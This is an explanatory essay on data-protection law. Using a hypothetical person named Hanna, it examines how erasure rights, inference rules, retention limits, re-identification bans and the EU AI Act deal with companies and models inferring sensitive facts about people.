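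DNA is the clearest example, because relatives share it whether or not they have any contact. In 2018, California police identified the serial killer known as the Golden State Killer by comparing crime-scene DNA with profiles that his distant relatives had uploaded to a genealogy website, where he had no profile of his own to erase.

Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* discusses what should happen if one sibling agrees to share their genetic data and the other wants it deleted. If Hanna's brother has his DNA tested, his file contains a good deal of information about her risk of inherited disease, so she could argue that it is partly about her. Deleting the file would override his decision about his own body, but keeping it would mean that her refusal to be tested protects her much less. The article suggests that lawmakers may have to consider privacy at the level of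 a family or group, though a group right would still need a rule for members who disagree.

Ordinary posts raise the same conflict in a milder form. If Hanna's sister writes "drove Hanna to the neurologist again", the social network holds personal data about Hanna. She can ask the network to erase it, and the network would have to weigh her request against her sister's freedom of expression. If the sister writes only that nerve trouble runs in the family, without naming anyone, Hanna has little to base a request on, but anyone who knows they are sisters can still infer that Hanna may have it too.

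### Patterns learned from strangers

An inference about Hanna needs some information about her and a pattern that connects it to the fact she wants to hide. In the experiment by Kosinski and colleagues, the information was a person's own likes, and the pattern was the weights the model had learned from volunteers. If Hanna erases her likes, the company has nothing to multiply the weights by, but the weights stay the same because the model learned them without her data.

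Hanna has no right to have the volunteers' records erased, or the general pattern the company learned from them, because the GDPR gives people rights only over data that relate to them. The records relate to the volunteers, and the pattern relates to nobody in particular. The volunteers could have their own records erased, but they have no reason to do so for Hanna's sake. Even if thousands of them did, the company could learn the same pattern from other people's records.

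Erasing Hanna's records can therefore only bring a guess about her back to the average for people like her. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of office workers her age have a nerve condition in the hand, but 30% of those who buy wrist supports and search for numb fingers do. A company with records of her doing both would put her chance at 30%. If those records were erased, its estimate would fall to 4%, provided it still knew her age and type of job. A few posts by her friends could raise the estimate again.

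When erasure leaves a company with only a group average, it protects a rare condition well, because the average reveals almost nothing about one person. It protects a common trait much less. If 70% of the people in Hanna's neighbourhood vote for the same party, a company that knows only her postcode can guess her vote with a 70% chance of being right.

Hanna does gain a right when a company applies the pattern to her and stores the result as a label, but by then the company has already drawn the conclusion. If the company calculates the answer each time and stores nothing, as a chatbot might when someone asks about her, there may be no label for her to find.

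## Rules that limit retention and inference directly

Erasing a person's records does not always prevent companies from inferring facts about them, because old copies survive, the person creates new records, other people's data reveal facts about them, and models trained on the erased records retain what they learned. Some laws therefore limit how long companies may keep anyone's data, or which conclusions they may draw and use. These rules can protect people who never request erasure, but they are hard to enforce because an inference may leave no record.

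### Whether an inference is personal data

Hanna can use Article 17 against the label "likely to change jobs" only if the label is her personal data. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice support different conclusions about whether it is.

In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the "minute", an internal document in which an official explained the proposed decision. The CJEU held that the applicant's name, religion and other details in the minute were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not, because it was at most information about how the authority had applied the law. Nor can an applicant check the analysis for accuracy and have it corrected, as they could with a wrong birth date. Brouwer and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2015), in *Access to Personal Data and the Right to Good Governance*, considered the judgment relevant to the concept of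 personal data in general. If a company's assessment of Hanna resembled a legal analysis, she would have no right to see it or have it erased.

The CJEU took a broader view in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, wanted his script from an exam he had failed. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. Opinions and assessments count as personal data if their content, purpose or effect links them to a person. Hanna's label seems to meet all three tests, because it describes her, the company made it to decide how to treat her, and it may affect which advertisements she sees.

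*Nowak* also suggests that erasure may be more useful than correction. A candidate can't have wrong answers corrected, and an examiner's comment is inaccurate only if it misrecords what the examiner thought. By the same logic, Hanna's label could be an accurate record of a bad prediction. But the court accepted that a candidate may be able to have the script and comments erased once nobody can challenge the result. A prediction that a company no longer needs is in a similar position.

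After *Nowak*, scholars still disagreed about whether Article 17 gives people a right to have inferences deleted. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, by Wachter and Mittelstadt, reports that some doubted the article covers inferences at all, while others thought a company's spending on an inference would outweigh a request to delete it. Wachter and Mittelstadt replied that nearly every business could use the cost argument, which would leave little of the right. Their reply is persuasive, since Article 17 contains no exception for data that were expensive to produce.

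### Ordinary data that reveal sensitive facts

In August 2022, the CJEU ruled on a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. The state published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner, which can reveal the person's sexual orientation. The court held that the stricter rules for sensitive data also protect data that reveal sensitive information indirectly, through comparison or deduction.

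A literal reading of the ruling could extend these stricter rules to Hanna's search about numb fingers and her purchase of a wrist support. A record could also become sensitive years later, when a better model makes the deduction possible. Few other rules in European law deal with long-term inference this effectively.

However, the court did not say how reliable the deduction has to be. A partner's name makes the deduction easy, but a like for "Britney Spears" is only weak evidence. If every weak clue counted, nearly all personal data would be sensitive, and companies could no longer use the category to decide which data needs special care. The American legal scholar Daniel Solove made this objection in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) and proposed that the law regulate uses of data according to their harm and risk.

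### California's rules on inferences

California's privacy law lists inferences as personal information. In March 2022, the state's attorney general and his deputy concluded in *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022) that a business must show people the inferences it has made about them if it drew those inferences from the kinds of information listed in the law and used them to build a profile. A shop must disclose its prediction of what a customer is likely to do, but not a full postal code it worked out only to deliver a parcel.

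A company has to disclose an inference regardless of where the underlying information came from. If Hanna lived in Sacramento and a broker inferred "possible nerve condition" from public records, it would have to show her the inference even if it did not have to show her the records. A company may protect its algorithm as a trade secret, but if it withholds an inference on that ground, it has to prove that the inference is itself a trade secret. Bonta and Lee had received no concrete example of such an inference. Courts don't have to follow the opinion, though they usually give such opinions some weight.

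California's right to know covers information collected "about" a person, as Bonta and Lee stressed, but its general right to delete covers only information collected "from" them. A supermarket in Sacramento might therefore show Hanna a label but refuse to delete it, although a data broker could not refuse on that ground under the Delete Act.

Since 2025, California's definition of personal information has also included information held in AI systems that can output it, as Stanford Law School notes. In principle, people can now use their deletion rights against such a system. Higa, Bedikian and Costa (2025), in *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead*, consider this a significant step but question how well the state will enforce it and whether it covers the data used for training. The change does not cover general patterns.

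### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that data protection law gives people some control over which data a company collects but very little over what the company concludes from that data. They proposed a new right covering "high-risk" inferences. An inference would qualify if it invades someone's privacy or damages their reputation, or is likely to. It would also qualify if a company uses it for an important decision and it is hard to verify, as predictions and opinions are.

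Before using such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to explain three things:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

Suppose the supermarket wants to sell the label "likely to change jobs" to employers. It would have to justify using grocery purchases for this and show how often the label is right. If 50 of 1,000 customers are about to change jobs, and the model labels 30 of them and 95 of the other 950, only 30 of the 125 labels (24%) are correct. Hanna could not calculate this percentage from her own file, which contains only one label.

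People could also challenge an inference afterwards and supply more information. The company would not have to change the inference, because Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted to leave companies free to make their own assessments. In this respect the proposal is weaker than erasure, because the company could keep its label for Hanna even if she showed that it was wrong.

Its advantage is that it would apply to inferences from any source, including labels bought from another company. Wachter and Mittelstadt point out that companies can avoid many current rules by building profiles from anonymous data or other people's data. Their example is a shopping trolley that recommends products based on its contents and how fast the customer pushes it, without identifying anyone.

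The idea has a precedent in German law, which from 2010 required credit scores to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and prohibited scores based only on a person's address. Germany has since replaced that law, and no country appears to have adopted the broader right by December 2026.

Later judgments have answered part of the complaint. In December 2023, in a second SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The person can then contest the score and ask for a human review. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach such a decision. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's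 interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

These rights come closer to what Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted, but they apply only to automated decisions with serious effects, and people normally use them after the decision. They usually would not cover an advertising label. One difficulty with the proposed right is that somebody has to decide what counts as "acceptable". Wachter and Mittelstadt did not want companies to make this judgment alone, so an authority would need enough staff to review the explanations. Otherwise, companies could meet the requirement just by filling in another form.

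### Deletion by default

Under the GDPR's storage limit, a company may keep data that identify people only for as long as it needs the data. The duty applies even if nobody makes a request, but the company generally chooses the period. The Court of Justice considered limits on advertising data in October 2024, in a case brought by the privacy activist Max Schrems against Meta. It ruled that a social network that uses personal data for advertising may not use all the data it has without limits on time or type, but it did not set a specific period.

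Some companies delete records automatically. Since 2020, Google has set new accounts to delete search and app activity after 18 months, unless the user chooses otherwise. People who already had accounts had to switch this on themselves.

Automatic expiry has an advantage over erasure requests because it also covers people who never ask and records that people have forgotten. If Hanna has used a service steadily for ten years, a thief who breaks in today gets ten years of her records if the service keeps everything, but only 15% of them if it deletes each record after 18 months. New records expire in turn, so she doesn't have to repeat a request. Her friends' records expire too, which reduces what the company can learn about her from them.

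Deleting data on an expiry date doesn't remove copies that others have already made, or what a model learned before then. It also fails if the company keeps the conclusions it drew from the data. Suppose the supermarket deletes purchase records after a year, but each month uses recent purchases to update a customer's existing health score. The score can carry information from a 2026 purchase into 2036, although the purchase record was deleted in 2027. The score therefore needs an expiry date too, and the company should not use the old score to calculate the new one.

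The surest way to avoid a surviving copy is not to collect the record. In December 2023, Google announced that it would store people's location timelines on their phones by default, instead of on its servers. Higa and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI, training models on users' own devices and keeping the raw data there, but acknowledge that this needs a lot of computing power. This approach also leaves a trained model that can recognise general patterns, even if nobody can extract Hanna's messages from it.

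### What old records are worth

Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found little evidence that shorter retention made search results less accurate, although companies often defend long retention by saying that old data improve their services. Their paper, *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), examined changes that search engines had made under pressure from regulators. Yahoo, for example, had cut the time it kept identifiable search logs from 13 months to 90 days.

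The finding weakens the case for keeping years of searches, but a measure of accuracy across all searches could miss a loss that affects only rare ones. The search engines also removed identifying details from their logs but may have kept the rest, so they could still learn from old searches. A chatbot that helps someone with a long project may depend on that person's history far more than a search engine did in 2008.

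*Time and the Value of Data* (2022), by Ehsan Valavi and colleagues, found that 100 megabytes of seven-year-old text were about as useful as 50 megabytes of current text for training a model to predict the next word. Valavi and colleagues also argued that adding old data can make a model less accurate if the world has changed. A company that deletes old text therefore loses some training value, but new text can replace much of it.

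A strong argument for expiry is that a record can lose most of its value to a company while much of the risk to the person remains. Hanna's taste in films may change within a few years, so a comment from 2016 is of little use for recommending films to her now. But the same comment could still link her old nickname to her name, and a record of a chronic illness may be true for life.

### Bans on re-identification and sensitive profiling

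The law can ban a use of data even if the data were never erased. In the United Kingdom, it has been a crime since 2018 to re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified them. Researchers who test whether de-identification works have a defence if they act in the public interest and promptly report what they find. The EU has no general offence like this, but its Data Governance Act bars people who reuse certain protected public-sector data from re-identifying anyone. Under the GDPR, a company that links a nickname to Hanna also needs a legal basis, because it is using her personal data.

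The British offence would cover someone who works out that "customer 48213" is Hanna. It probably doesn't cover identifying her from her film comments, because she chose the nickname herself and no organisation de-identified them. This kind of attack, which language models have made much easier, may therefore fall outside a law written for medical records and customer files.

Other rules prohibit certain kinds of profiling. Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has banned online platforms (except small ones) from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as their health or religion. The ban applies even if the person consents. Combined with the 2022 ruling on indirect clues, it could apply broadly, but platforms may still be able to target much the same people using other data.

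In 2022, Facebook removed advertising categories related to health, race, politics, religion and sexual orientation. It removed "Hispanic culture" but left "Spanish language", according to reporting cited by Goethals and colleagues. They argue that removing categories can't solve the problem, because a model that chooses who sees an advertisement can learn the same distinction from millions of ordinary pages. An authority would have to check who sees the advertisements as well as the list of categories.

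The EU's AI Act bans several uses of AI outright. The following bans have applied since February 2025:

- building or expanding face recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- using biometric data, such as a face or voice, to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation
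- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits.

The bans have some exceptions, such as for certain police work with biometric data. Breaking a ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Clearview built its database in the way the first ban describes, but European authorities would probably have as much trouble collecting this fine as they have had with the others.

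The second ban applies only to biometric data, which doesn't include ordinary text. A company may not use AI to guess Hanna's politics from her face, but the ban doesn't stop it from guessing them from her forum comments. The ban also doesn't cover guesses about health, so her nerve condition is protected mainly by the GDPR's rules on sensitive data. Those rules allow a company to infer the condition if she gives explicit consent or another exception applies.

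### Which failures the rules address

In the table, "limits use" means the data or model remains, but a company may break the law by using it for a prohibited inference.

| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Surviving copies | New records | Other people's data | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing a stored label | Yes, in the EU and for California's brokers | No | No, except through California's repeated deletions | Removes the label, not the source | No |
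| Right to reasonable inferences | No | Limits use | Limits use | Limits use | Limits use |
| Automatic expiry | Only as a general storage limit in the EU | Prevents some later copies | Yes, after a delay | Yes, if their records expire too | Only later models |
| Not collecting | Partly, as a duty to collect no more than necessary | Yes, for records never made | Yes | Only if it covers them too | Only later models |
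| Ban on re-identification | In some countries and for some data | Limits use | Limits use | Limits use | Limits use |
| Bans on kinds of profiling | Yes, for certain traits and uses | Limits use | Limits use | Limits use | Limits use |

A country that wants to limit long-term inference has good reason to adopt both expiry rules and use bans. Expiry reduces the material available to someone who ignores the law, and a use ban still applies to material that was copied before it expired.

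### Research and personalisation

Strict limits could prevent useful research. A study of how an illness develops may need decades of records, and Kosinski and colleagues had to predict sensitive traits to show that likes reveal them. The GDPR allows longer storage for research, statistics and archives if there are safeguards. Wachter and Mittelstadt would require a justification only before large-scale use, so companies could still explore new methods. These exceptions address much of this concern, though a company may describe ordinary product development as research.

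The rules also disadvantage some of the people they are meant to help. Goethals and colleagues report complaints from medical researchers and climate activists that Facebook's changes made it harder to reach relevant audiences. They also object that a general ban is paternalistic, since a gay user who feels safe may welcome advertisements for drag shows. They would rather let each person choose which inferences to block. After John, the user in their experiment, hid whole groups of related likes, 149 of his 175 likes were still available for personalisation.

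Individual choice works well for people who know what a company can infer, but most people don't. A reasonable compromise would block sensitive profiling by default and let people switch it on. The Digital Services Act doesn't let people opt in to advertising based on sensitive data, probably because platforms are good at getting people to consent.

### Inferences that nobody can see

An employer who infers that Hanna is ill can decide not to interview her, and she won't know why. If the employer asked a chatbot and saved nothing, an inspector may find no evidence. Lermen and colleagues needed only a few dollars and a language model to identify a person, so banning such searches won't stop a determined stalker.

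Authorities can test companies from outside. They could invent two customers who differ only in whether they bought a wrist support, and compare the insurance offers they receive. If the offers differ repeatedly, the insurer is probably using the purchase or something linked to it. These tests can't detect a landlord who looks up one tenant, but they work for large companies that make thousands of similar decisions and can affect the most people.

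### Free speech

Drawing a conclusion from lawful information is part of ordinary thought, and publishing the conclusion is speech. A reporter may infer from a minister's cancelled appointments that he is seriously ill, and the public may need to know. The philosophy paper *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses an "Inference Principle", under which people who obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. The philosophers Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson had argued earlier that someone who makes one fact public does not automatically give up privacy over everything others can infer from it.

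In the United States, the conflict is also constitutional. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors. The court treated the law as a restriction on speech, partly because it singled out marketers while letting others use the same records. A broad ban on drawing inferences would probably face a similar challenge.

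A law can avoid much of this conflict by regulating decisions instead of thoughts or publications. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids employers to use genetic information in hiring or firing, and health insurers to use it in setting premiums. It covers relatives' genetic tests and family medical history, so it would protect an American in Hanna's position even if the information came from her brother's DNA test or her sister's post. But the act does not cover life insurance, and an employer could still use a shopping record that suggests the same illness without revealing anything about her genes or family.
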